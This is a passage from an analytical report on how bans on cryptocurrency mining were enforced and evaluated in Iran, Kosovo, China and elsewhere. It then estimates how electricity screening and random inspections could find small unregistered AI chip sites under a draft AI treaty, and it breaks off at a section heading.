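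In December 2024, reporters asked the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, whether companies or individuals were organising illegal mining. He said the authorities had found both large organised operations and domestic ones, but he gave no number and named nobody. There is good evidence that people mined inside public institutions, but the claim that armed men protect the largest mines still comes mainly from the government's opponents. If it is true, better detection would not help, because inspectors could find those mines and still be unable to close them.

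### Kosovo's emergency ban

Kosovo, a country of about 1.8 million people, gets most of its electricity from two coal-fired power stations. One of them shut down in late 2021, when imported power was very expensive across Europe. In December the government declared a 60-day state of emergency. ITPro's *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to avoid nation-wide energy blackouts* reports that a technical committee on energy supply recommended action against mining. On 4 January 2022 the economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, announced a ban on all cryptocurrency mining.

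Police made their first large seizures within days. On 8 January they and the customs agency took 272 rigs in Leposavic, in the north, and arrested one person. The same day they seized 39 more north of the capital, Pristina. On 9 January they stopped a vehicle carrying 116 graphics cards and other parts near the town of Drenas, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery*. By 12 January police had seized nearly 430 mining devices, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported in *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*.

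The finance minister, Hekuran Murati, said that the confiscated equipment had used as much electricity as 500 homes, at a cost of €60,000 to €120,000 a month. If Murati meant the 272 rigs from Leposavic and each drew 3.3 kW, they used about 650,000 kWh a month. That implies a price of 9 to 18 euro cents per kWh, which is believable for emergency imports. The total saving was still small, since all 430 devices would have drawn about 1.4 MW, a twentieth of the load that Iranian police say they removed in four months of 2026.

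The announcement of the ban was enough to stop some miners. A man whom RFE/RL calls Dragan had mined for four years on the balcony of a flat in North Mitrovica, earning up to €2,000 a month, about five times the average income. He said he was shutting down because he feared losing equipment worth €20,000 to €30,000. Other owners tried to sell their equipment. The day after the ban, RFE/RL found new rigs for sale online, including a batch of 100.

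The ban's legal basis was doubtful. Kosovo had no law on cryptocurrency mining, and a bill drafted in October 2021 was still waiting in parliament. Arber Jashari, a lawyer in Kosovo, argued that the government therefore lacked sufficient grounds to ban it. Ardian Alaj, who co-owned a cryptocurrency exchange in Pristina, pointed out that many owners had imported their rigs openly and paid about 29.5% in customs duty and tax. Some had bought them with loans, so an owner who had followed every rule until January could lose the machine and still have to repay the bank.

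### The unbilled north

Most residents of four municipalities in northern Kosovo (North Mitrovica, Zubin Potok, Zvecan and Leposavic) are Serbs, many of whom reject Kosovo's independence. When the ban began, people there had not paid for electricity since 1999, the year NATO bombed Serbia to end its crackdown on Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Kosovo's government put the cost at about €12 million a year. "We don't pay for electricity here, so why not produce [cryptocurrency]," Dragan told RFE/RL.

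Free electricity removed the cost that usually limits mining and also made mining harder to police. Miners who received no bill had no reason to bypass the meter and could not fall behind on payments, so the power company lost two of the usual signs of mining. It could still look for high loads in the network, but it could hardly threaten to disconnect one household for non-payment when its neighbours did not pay either. Police had to enforce a ban issued by a government whose authority much of the local population disputed.

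In April 2023 police seized 174 rigs in Zubin Potok and, two days later, 20 more, bne IntelliNews reported. The first raid took place on Orthodox Good Friday, and the Serbian government's office for Kosovo called it further harassment of Serbs. The chief of staff to Kosovo's president replied that Serbia was supporting crime and presenting a police operation as an attack on local people, according to Digital Money Box's *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*. In Kosovo, seizing fewer than 200 machines can turn into a dispute between governments, a problem that a utility in Texas or Malaysia does not face.

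The government renewed the ban in August 2022, and police were still enforcing it in those 2023 raids. Northern residents still had large unpaid electricity bills at the time. It is unclear whether the ban remains in force in late 2026, or whether northern households now pay for their power. If they do, mining there has become less attractive even if the ban has lapsed.

Kosovo's police moved faster than Iran's, seizing hundreds of rigs in just over a week, and small owners seem to have taken the threat seriously. But nobody published an estimate of how many rigs had been running, so it is unclear whether police took most of them or a few per cent. The 2023 raids show only that some people were mining in the north 15 months after the ban began. Those miners may have ignored the ban from the start, or stopped in 2022 and resumed when raids became less frequent.

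### Why miners start again

Dragan said that a miner who spent €3,000 to €4,000 on equipment could easily make about €300 a month. With free electricity, the machine would pay for itself in 10 to 13 months, and nearly everything it earned after that would be profit. A miner whose rig is seized by the police can make the same calculation for a replacement, adding the risk of another raid.

The S21 XP, the current rig described earlier, earns about $321 a month when a bitcoin costs about $77,700. Suppose that it costs $4,000, which is within the range Dragan gave, wears out after three years, and runs on Iranian power at 0.2 cents per kWh. Suppose also that its owner faces the highest of the risks calculated above, a 10% chance of losing it each year, or about 0.9% a month.

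| Item | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Earnings | $321 |
| Electricity | −$5 |
| Wear ($4,000 over 36 months) | −$111 |
| Risk of confiscation (0.9% of $4,000) | −$35 |
| **Profit with confiscation only** | **$170** |
| Risk of the maximum fine (0.9% of $12,000) | −$105 |
| **Profit with confiscation and fine** | **$65** |

The miner still expects to make money even if everyone caught pays the maximum fine. This calculation overstates the expected loss because it values a seized rig at its full price, regardless of age. Police would have to seize nearly half of all rigs every year for confiscation alone to wipe out the profit. Adding the maximum fine each time would lower that to about one in seven. If the real chance of being caught in Iran is 1% to 3% a year, neither penalty reduces the miner's expected profit much.

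A licence would be less profitable. At the 2021 tariff of 4.6 cents, a licensed owner of the same rig would pay $122 a month for electricity and keep $88 after wear. A four-month shutdown each year would cut the $88 to about $22, less than the unlicensed miner expects after confiscation and the maximum fine.

The calculation is less favorable to the government when the rig is old. A machine of average efficiency for mid-2024 earns only about $140 a month, so miners elsewhere have reason to sell it cheaply. If an Iranian miner bought one for $500, it would pay for itself in under four months. Because the fine depends on the machine's value, it would be at most $1,500. Fines set this way are lowest for old rigs, which use the most electricity per coin.

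The bill before Iran's parliament could correct this by tying the payment to the electricity used, but much depends on the price that officials apply. The old rig uses about 2,400 kWh a month. Four times the value of that power is $19 at the subsidised price, but $192 at a production cost of 2 cents per kWh, which is more than the rig earned. The miner would pay only if caught, and only for the months of use that officials can prove.

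Raids may also scare off hobbyists while leaving professionals in business, a difference that averages don't show. Dragan kept all his equipment on one balcony, and a single raid would have cost him more than a year's income, so he had good reason to stop even if a raid was unlikely. If each flat had a 10% chance of being raided in a year, an operator with 50 rigs spread evenly across ten flats would lose about five rigs a year and could replace them from the profits of the rest.

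Charging Iranians the full production cost of electricity would not stop mining if that cost is only 2 cents per kWh, because the S21 XP is profitable up to about 8 cents, even allowing for wear. It would also raise every household's bill. Mining becomes more attractive whenever the price of bitcoin rises faster than the number of competing machines. Mashhadi, then the grid's spokesman, blamed the growth of mining in January 2021 on a rise in the price of bitcoin from $8,000 to more than $30,000.

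Iran has also tried to make replacement rigs harder to get. In late 2024 the communications ministry told large online retailers to remove advertisements for mining machines and for courses on how to use them, according to bne IntelliNews. But smugglers were bringing rigs in by boat and through unofficial border crossings, and an advertising ban doesn't stop people who already know a smuggler from buying them.

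## Judging whether a ban has worked

Iran's counts of confiscated rigs did not show whether mining there was growing or shrinking. China's ban left better data, yet people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China. Seven months later, the South China Morning Post relied on the same data series for *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022).

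Provincial electricity statistics suggest that the truth lay between those two reports. The ban's effect looks even smaller after counting the mining that started in other countries to replace what China had closed.

### What the mining pools recorded

China's share of the world's Bitcoin hash rate fell from 34.3% in June 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). It was 21.1% in January 2022, the last month in the series.

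The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance builds the series from data supplied by a few mining pools. Each pool uses its miners' internet addresses to work out how much of its hash rate comes from each country, and sends the Centre only those totals. The participating pools handled 32–38% of the world's hash rate, and the Centre assumes that the rest is distributed across countries in the same way. Most of these pools used to have their headquarters in China, which may have tilted the sample towards Chinese miners.

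A miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy in Germany counts as a miner in Germany. The 2022 data put 3.1% of the world's mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Inside China, one pool's location data visibly overstated mining in Zhejiang, so the researchers divided that province's total among the other provinces.

Miners normally have a reason to avoid distant proxies. A slow connection delays the announcement of a winning block, which earns nothing if another miner's block spreads first. But that loss is small compared with having the police take the machines, so a ban makes the location data unreliable.

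The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance itself doubted that mining had suddenly returned to China in September. The country's hash rate appeared to jump from zero to 30.5 EH/s in a month, which would have taken about 277,000 good rigs of the time. Nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites for them so quickly. The Centre thought it more likely that many miners had kept working behind foreign proxies, then grown confident enough to use local ones. A CoinDesk columnist reached the same conclusion.

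Cambridge's other figures support this. The United States had 42.7 EH/s in August, or 35.4% of the network, so the whole network totaled about 121 EH/s. The same calculation gives about 137 EH/s for September. The network grew by 16 EH/s while China's recorded hash rate grew by 30 EH/s, so recorded mining elsewhere fell by about 14 EH/s in one month. Foreign miners may have switched off some machines, but it is more likely that roughly half of China's gain came from rigs that had already been running there under foreign addresses.

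Many machines did stop, however. The network's total hash rate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and was back at 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, on 21 December. One-day figures are imprecise because they depend on how quickly miners happen to find blocks, but false addresses do not affect the total. The closures of May and June were therefore real, although the zero recorded for July and August is probably wrong.

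China's share of the network is also a poor guide to how much mining was left. The share fell from 22.3% in September 2021 to 21.1% in January 2022, but the network was growing, so China's hash rate rose from 30 to about 40 EH/s. Judging by its average share before the ban, China probably had half of the network in January 2021, which would put its hash rate then at about 75 EH/s. If so, its hash rate a year later was a little over half of what it had been.

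### Electricity use in the mining provinces

George and colleagues avoided much of the location problem by measuring electricity. They used the pool data only to identify the four main mining provinces, then compared monthly electricity use there with use in China's other 27 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. Under this difference-in-differences design, if consumption grew by 10% in the other provinces after the ban but by only 5% in the mining provinces, they would attribute the 5-percentage-point difference to the ban. They also adjusted for weather and for each province's usual seasonal pattern and long-term trend.

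China's ban cut electricity use in the average mining province by an estimated 1,170 GWh a month, about 5% of the province's previous use. The estimated reduction across the four provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, an average load of about 6.4 GW. That is equivalent to the draw of 1.9 million rigs, or 0.59% of China's electricity use.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 669 GWh and a 95% range that runs from a fall of about 2,480 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. A variant that gives more weight to provinces resembling the mining ones produces a slightly smaller estimated fall of 1,039 GWh, with a narrower range that excludes zero.

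The results for individual provinces are harder to explain:

| Province | Change in monthly electricity use |
|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 GWh |
| Yunnan | −1,738 GWh |
| Xinjiang | −444 GWh |
| Sichuan | +354 GWh (not statistically significant) |

ForkLog describes Xinjiang as the informal capital of Bitcoin mining in 2021, yet Xinjiang's electricity use fell by less than a sixth as much as Inner Mongolia's. Inner Mongolia accounts for about 60% of the estimated effect, so if something besides the mining ban reduced its electricity use in 2021, the paper overstates the ban's effect.

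The researchers tested two such explanations by adding controls for Covid-19 restrictions, for economic activity (inferred from each province's brightness at night) and for the energy warnings of June 2021. The estimate remained between 1,127 and 1,247 GWh. But Inner Mongolia was not among the nine provinces that received a warning, so the control for warnings would miss any measures the region took on its own initiative against other heavy users of power.

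An outside estimate suggests that the total is roughly the right size. According to Fortune (2021), the research firm Rystad Energy estimated that Chinese Bitcoin mining used about 86 TWh in 2020, an average load of 9.8 GW. The fall that George and colleagues measured is about two-thirds of that load. Rystad's figure also comes from a model, so the comparison is only a rough check.

The paper says little about the return of mining. It treats the zero in the pool data as evidence that the ban shut mining down, and adds that some miners later resumed but that mining stayed well below its old level. Its main estimate is a single average for the 27 months from May 2021 to July 2023. Miners who went back to drawing grid power in the four provinces therefore reduce the estimated effect, but the average can't show whether the effect faded over time.

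Miners who moved to other Chinese provinces would bias the estimate the other way, because they would raise electricity use in the comparison group. This bias is probably small. Even if all the 40 EH/s recorded in January 2022 had moved, efficient rigs would have used about 850 GWh a month, or 32 GWh in each of the 27 provinces, compared with the estimated effect of 1,170 GWh. Off-grid power is a more serious problem, because a rig that moves from the grid to a private connection at a small dam looks the same in these statistics as a rig that has stopped.

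There is fairly good evidence that the ban achieved one of the government's aims, freeing electricity for other users. Power stations in the mining provinces generated about as much as before, but the average mining province exported 1,679 GWh more a month to other provinces, an increase of 14%. Some of that came from two large dams that opened in June 2021, but Inner Mongolia also exported more without any new capacity, so the dams don't explain the whole increase.

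### Relocation to the United States

Because the supply of new bitcoins is fixed, China's closures raised the earnings of miners elsewhere, whether or not Chinese miners shipped their machines abroad. Fred Thiel, head of the American company Marathon Digital, told The Information that the crackdown was good for the company. Mining companies outside China could spend the extra income on new rigs.

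The US share of the network had already doubled in the first half of 2021, from 10.6% to 21.8%, and reached 37.8% in January 2022. George and colleagues found that US imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to imports of similar electronic products. The increase peaked several months after China's ban, and much of the equipment went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. George and colleagues conclude that rising American demand explains the trade better than Chinese owners getting rid of idle rigs.

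Electricity use then rose by 416 GWh a month in each of five American mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California), or 2,078 GWh in all. Businesses accounted for the increase, while household use stayed about the same. Old coal plants supplied much of the extra power. In the mining states they ran 1.8 more hours a day after the ban, while those elsewhere in the country ran less.

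George and colleagues estimate that relocation cancelled 31% of the ban's effect on electricity use and 37% of its effect on generation from fossil fuels. Both percentages appear too low because of how the researchers interpreted their own equation. They analyse the United States and China together and report that electricity use rose by 419 GWh in each American mining state and fell by 1,692 GWh in each Chinese mining province. The 31% is the total rise across five states divided by the total fall across four provinces.

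But the equation measures the Chinese figure relative to the American one, so it includes the American increase as well as the Chinese fall. Subtracting the American increase of 419 GWh leaves a fall of 1,273 GWh per province, close to the 1,170 GWh estimated for China alone. Relocation then cancels about 41% of the effect on electricity use, or 44% using the separate estimates for the two countries (2,078 and 4,679 GWh). The same correction raises the fossil-fuel figure from 37% to about 54%.

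California's electricity use rose by 759 GWh a month, more than a third of the total American increase, but the paper found no press reports of large mines there and suggests that some of the state's recorded miners may have been proxies. Cambridge put 7.9% of American mining in California at the end of 2021. With efficient rigs, that share would have used about 120 GWh a month, less than a sixth of the state's increase. Something else must explain most of the rest, unless mining in the state grew enormously in the next year and a half. Leaving California out cuts the American increase to about 1,250 GWh a month, or 27% of the Chinese fall.

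A range of about 27% to 44% for electricity is therefore more realistic than a single figure of one-third, and it covers only the United States. The estimate lacks monthly data on electricity use in Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran. Its only evidence of how much American mining would have grown without the ban comes from earlier trends and the comparison with other states.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang and had cheap coal power, so it was an obvious place to send rigs. By July 2021 it had the third-largest share of the world's hash rate, and it generated 87% of its electricity from fossil fuels, according to Fortune. Its share of the hash rate reached 18.1% in August, and its hash rate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October. Efficient rigs would have drawn about 800 MW at that peak. If all of them had replaced rigs in China, Kazakhstan would have cancelled up to another 13% of the ban's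 effect on electricity use.

The boom did not last. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that repeated power cuts in late 2021, then a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022, forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. New policies changed the power prices Chinese owners had agreed overnight, according to FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026), an article on Chinese miners abroad.

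Mining in Kazakhstan fell slowly, and in January 2022 it was still at 24.8 EH/s, just 9% below its peak. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that it was down to about 15 EH/s by mid-2026 and that Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries. Philpot attributes this to electricity rationing, a rule that miners must sell coins through the country's official financial centre, and action against illegal operators. Kazakhstan's share of the network fell by over 90% from August 2021, but its hash rate fell by only about 45% from the peak.

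Chinese owners also ran into trouble in other countries. An investor quoted by FintecDaily recalled that the worst experience was in Ethiopia, where the power supply at one point dropped to about 23% of the normal level and many machines sat idle. A government that receives miners can also drive them out, but the rigs may then start up in a third country, which would not show up in China's or Kazakhstan's electricity statistics.

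### How much mining China has now

Cambridge's series stops in January 2022, so later figures come from companies that serve the mining industry. The table combines Cambridge's estimates with those of Hashrate Index. The hash rates for June 2021 and January 2022 are calculated from the published shares.

| Date | China's share | China's hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34.3% | about 41 EH/s |
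| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| March 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

China had the third-largest share of Bitcoin mining in 2025 and 2026, behind the United States and Russia. CryptoQuant, another data company, gave a higher estimate, 15–20% in late 2025, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Both estimates could be wrong if miners disguise their location, and because of the ban, miners in China have more reason to appear foreign than to appear Chinese.

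Sales of mining machines can also indicate whether a ban has worked. Canaan, a large manufacturer, made 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. An unnamed source put the share at over half in the second quarter of 2025. Weak sales elsewhere would also raise the share, and Chinese buyers might send the machines abroad, but an increase from 3% to 30% is hard to explain without new mining in China.

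Much of the mining has returned to Xinjiang, which has cheap electricity that it cannot send to other provinces. Miners told Reuters that they had started there in late 2024 and that new projects were under construction. The report, carried by GulfBase (2025), also mentions a boom in data centres in energy-rich provinces. The new mining projects sound larger than a pair of rigs in a flat. A mine big enough to need construction also needs a power supplier, so local tolerance may explain the return as much as concealment does.

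A government that banned mining to save power would care more about electricity use than hash rate. China's hash rate is now nearly three times what it was in January 2022, which on its own would suggest that the ban has failed, but new rigs do far more work with the same electricity. If Chinese machines are as efficient as the world average, China's 12.2% share of the global hash rate would use 20 to 23 TWh a year, about a quarter of Rystad's estimate for 2020.

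The authorities seem to have acted against the revival. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) described rumours of police raids in Xinjiang that October. ForkLog reported that people had been describing such raids since June, but that the police had not confirmed them. After the Reuters report, the central bank restated that cryptocurrencies were illegal.

In mid-December 2025, Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 rigs had shut down in China. These numbers are consistent with each other, since they imply 250 TH/s per rig, which is normal. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, found industry sources who confirmed the 100 EH/s figure. However, the network's seven-day average hashrate had fallen by only 63 EH/s.

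TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) examined the hash rate of individual pools and concluded that the crackdown had removed only about 20 EH/s and that the rest of the dip had other causes. Later estimates agree with the lower number. China's hash rate fell from 145 EH/s in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) to 120 EH/s in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) for the second quarter. If it had shrunk only in proportion to the whole network, it would have been about 141 EH/s. The crackdown could explain the remaining 21 EH/s, about 15% of the mining then in China.

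The figures give no sign that enforcement was still reducing China's hash rate by mid-2026. It fell by 4% between March and June, while the world's fell by 6.3%. Philpot writes that action in Xinjiang "continues to bleed underground capacity", but attributes the worldwide decline mainly to miners switching off old machines after the price of bitcoin had dropped by about half since October 2025.

### Why seizure counts mislead

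Officials usually report raids, seizures and arrests because they can count them. Malaysian police have invited the press to watch a steamroller crush rows of confiscated rigs, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*. But a rise in seizures could mean that police are working harder, that they have better leads, or that there is more mining to find. Seizures would fall to zero if a ban worked perfectly, but also if police gave up enforcing it.

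A miner's risk of arrest depends on how many operators there are, including those not caught. The same article argues from a different ratio, 629 arrests to 75,000 machines, that miners can see the odds are in their favour. One person may own hundreds of machines, so that ratio does not measure the odds.

A seizure count is more useful alongside an estimate of the rigs still running. Malaysia seized about 17,000 rigs a year between 2022 and May 2026. Philpot puts Bitcoin mining there at about 6 EH/s, which would take around 55,000 rigs of a type that was good in 2021. On those figures, police were seizing the equivalent of almost a third of the stock each year, a far higher rate than any of the estimates for Iran. The rate would be lower if the rigs are older, if many of them mine other currencies, or if Malaysian miners conceal their location from the pools, because more rigs would then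 be running than the estimate suggests.

A national hash rate can also mislead when the government mines. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its hash rate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. Philpot cites a specialist who says the state runs most of the country's mining and is using power the grid cannot deliver to customers. The ban might be working well against private miners in residential areas, but no one could tell from the national total.

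### What a sound evaluation would need

No government has published an evaluation that would settle these doubts. One would need at least the following:

- **A stated aim and a matching unit.** Megawatts at the hour of peak demand suit a ban against blackouts. Worldwide emissions suit a ban for the climate.
- **A baseline from before the announcement.** Miners change their behaviour, and their internet addresses, as soon as they hear of a ban.
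- **A comparison group.** The bitcoin price affects mining everywhere, so a fall in one country means little until someone compares it with similar places that have no ban.
- **Two measures with different weaknesses.** Proxies distort pool data but not electricity data, while private generators do the reverse.
- **Several years of follow-up.** A study that ended in August 2021 would have found no mining in China at all.
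- **Figures from abroad.** They should include the countries with poor statistics, where displaced miners may prefer to go.
- **Random inspections.** Visits to suspicious addresses cannot show how many sites the enforcer's methods miss.

Random inspection is the most direct way to estimate how much mining remains hidden, but also the most expensive. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 randomly chosen premises in a city with one million premises and find no rigs. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of premises, or 3,000 sites, contain one. To lower that limit to 100 sites, they would have to visit about 30,000 premises and still find no rigs.

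Engineers could check the same number of homes more cheaply by choosing neighbourhood transformers at random instead of buildings. If each transformer serves 68 homes, about 440 would cover 30,000 homes. Briefly cutting the internet at each one, as in Dagestan, would show whether mining rigs were running there.

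## Using electricity data to find small AI sites

Inspectors can use random inspections to estimate how much hidden computing exists. If an operator needs many sites, inspectors also have a good chance of finding one without visiting most buildings. Parshall's paper on hidden AI sites combines random inspections with electricity data, which reduce the number of premises inspectors have to consider. No government has tried the method on AI chips, so the paper's estimates rest on building surveys, recorded power data and a simulation of AI training.

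### Why the limit is 16 chips

Parshall's smallest site has 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft AI treaty would allow at an unregistered site. The chips at such a site could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and their owners could not use them for banned training.

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working at half their theoretical speed would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because two years is impractically long for training one model, and partly because very few individuals own that many chips.

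They expected a limit this low to be hard to enforce. In their view, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They were unsure about 1,000 chips and thought the search might become quite difficult below 100.

One site could break another of the treaty's rules much sooner. The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, and 16 H100s would exceed it in about 73 days.

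### From chips to kilowatts

Parshall works out the electrical load of 16 H100s like this:

1. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, including its processors, memory and fans.
2. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip, so two servers draw about 16 kW.
3. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. With the 60% that Parshall assumes, the site draws about 26 kW.

Measurements support the second step. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that one such server drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model, and only 8.4 kW in a test meant to load it fully. Cooling is less certain, and its full range of 30–110% would put the site's draw between 21 and 34 kW.

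At 26 kW, the site draws about seven times the average load that put a home on the Sacramento utility's lists in 2023.

### A site with its own meter

Parshall thinks a site of this size is very unlikely in a home. The small transformers that serve American homes can typically carry 25 to 50 kW, so one site would use at least half of a transformer's capacity. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner running year-round.

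A 26 kW load is less unusual among businesses. According to a 2018 federal survey, about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings had an average load above 25 kW. A utility that looked only at total use would still have to check 16% of commercial buildings.

Load factor narrows the search much further, because few businesses use power as steadily as an AI site that trains around the clock. Parshall looked at hourly readings from 796 buildings with average loads of at least 50 kW. Only six, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

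If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 would use electricity as steadily as an AI site. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so an agency working at that rate could visit all 7,000 in about three months. But the sample has only six steady buildings, so the true number could easily be half or double that. The sample also consists mostly of university and public buildings, and it leaves out buildings that average between 25 and 50 kW.

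Some of the steady loads will be ordinary computers. The 2018 survey had no category for data centres, but by its estimate 116,000 buildings had a data-centre room. Many of those rooms presumably run day and night without any AI chips.

An operator who ran each site only half the time, so that its electricity use looked like a shop's, would need twice as many chips and sites to do the same computing, and inspectors would have twice as many sites to find.

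A hosted site escapes this screen, so Parshall turns to random inspections to find those.

### How many visits the inspectors need

Suppose that inspectors have a list of premises large enough to hide a site and visit some of them at random over two years. The number of visits they need is:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

- **k** is the number of visits over the two years.
- **N** is the number of premises on the list.
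- **g** is the chance of success that the inspectors want, where success means finding at least one site.
- **S** is the number of sites the operator is using.
- **d** is the chance that a visit to the right premises finds the site.

Inspectors visit any given site with probability k/N and find it with probability d × k/N, so all S sites escape with a probability of about (1 − d × k/N)^S. We get the formula by setting this equal to 1 − g, the risk of failure that the inspectors will accept, and solving for k.

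Parshall estimates that about 235,000 premises in the United States use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip site, and assumes that the utility would notice the extra load at premises that use less. Parshall estimates the number of sites with a simulator that Rahman (2026) built for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The simulator estimates how much computing an operator loses by dividing a training run among separate sites.

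A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the treaty's limit, would take 131 sites if it had to finish within two years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that every visit to the right place succeeds, the calculation is:

1. 0.05^(1/131) is about 0.9774.
2. 1 − 0.9774 is 0.0226, so inspectors must visit about 2.26% of the premises.
3. 2.26% of 235,000 is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year.

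A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 sites. Inspectors would then have to visit about 21% of the list, which comes to 24,000 visits a year. The smaller run is harder to catch because there are fewer sites to stumble on. If only half the visits to the right premises succeed, both figures double:

| Size of training run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year, d = 1 | Visits a year, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
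| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |

Nobody has measured d. An inspector may mistake AI machines for ordinary servers, or arrive after the operator has switched them off or moved them. Only one of the six figures in the table is above OSHA's 30,000 inspections a year, but d could be lower than 0.5.

The treaty's memory limit would help the inspectors. In the training method Rahman simulated, each site must hold a complete copy of the model, so the limit would force the operator to train a smaller model for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 298 sites instead of 131, and inspectors would need fewer than 1,200 visits a year.

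Using larger sites would not help the operator much either. Fewer than 1,000 premises in the country could hide a site of 2,048 chips, and inspectors could visit 95% of them in two years at 329 a year. Inspectors who did not know which size to look for would have to cover every size at once, which Parshall estimates would take 6,748 visits a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

However, the list may be too short, because it leaves out every business that uses less than five times as much power as the site, on the assumption that the utility has already checked those businesses. Parshall tested a simple version of that check, which flags any meter whose monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. Parshall added an artificial 25.6 kW load to records from 804 real meters and estimated that the check would miss 17–26% of sites at businesses with one to five times the site's load.

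Adding the missed businesses back to the list almost doubles the number of visits. If half the visits to the right premises also fail, the 131-site run takes about 10,000 visits a year and the 13-site run about 92,000. A better screen would reduce those numbers, but Parshall has not measured how well one would work.

A high chance of discovery would deter most operators. Parshall assumes that a rational operator breaks the rule only if the gain times the chance of escaping is greater than the penalty times the chance of being caught. At a 95% chance of discovery, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. By contrast, an Iranian miner's chance of losing a rig was probably no more than about 10% a year.

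### One site running a model

The formula works well for large training runs because the sites depend on each other. Inspectors who make 5,300 visits will find only about three of the 131 sites on average, so they need to trace the rest from those three. They should have evidence to follow, because sites that share a training run have to exchange results, and the same people may have bought and maintained the machines.

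A site that only runs a finished model may not be connected to any other. Parshall does not calculate this case, but the same formula applies. With S = 1, g = 0.95 and d = 1, inspectors must visit 95% of the list. That is about 223,000 visits in two years, nearly four times as many as OSHA makes. If only half the visits to the right premises succeeded, inspectors would have to go through the list 4.4 times, making more than a million visits.

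More such sites in the country would not make the job easier. Suppose 131 separate operators each ran a model at one hosted site. The 5,300 visits that would probably expose a shared training run would again find about three sites, but the other 128 would keep running. Inspectors would need the full 223,000 visits to stop 95% of the 131 sites.

The same difficulty applies to the smallest illegal training runs. Rahman calculates that less than $2 million of hardware would be enough to break the treaty's limit. At 2025 prices, that would buy about four sites with 16 H100s each, and by the formula, finding one of them would take roughly 62,000 visits a year. The method is therefore much better at preventing a secret attempt to match the leading AI companies than at enforcing the treaty's limit.

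### Smaller machines

Many models run on far fewer than 16 chips. A single server with eight H100s draws about 7.9 kW under heavy load, a little more than two current mining rigs. Running constantly, it would use almost 5,800 kWh a month, not counting cooling. An average American home with such a server would use far more than Sacramento's 2023 threshold of 2,800 kWh a month, but slightly less than its 2014 threshold of 7,000 kWh.

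A desktop machine is much harder to notice. Nvidia's DGX Station, with one newer AI chip, is rated at 1.6 kW, less than half of what a rig draws. Running it at full power all month would raise an average home's electricity use to about 2,050 kWh. A threshold low enough to catch this would also flag many ordinary homes.

Load factor is less useful for detecting inference than for detecting training. A training run keeps its chips busy until it finishes, but a machine that answers people's questions works only when questions arrive. If most of its users are awake at the same time, its power use will rise and fall over the day like that of an ordinary business.

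The draft treaty would allow all of these machines. A government would have to look for them only if it wanted to stop people from running a particular model. Scher and colleagues accept that this could become necessary if someone trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, and they expect controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training them.

Researchers have done little work on enforcement at this scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews ways to verify an AI agreement but considers only specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether people could also break such an agreement with consumer GPUs or ordinary processors.

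### Telling training from inference

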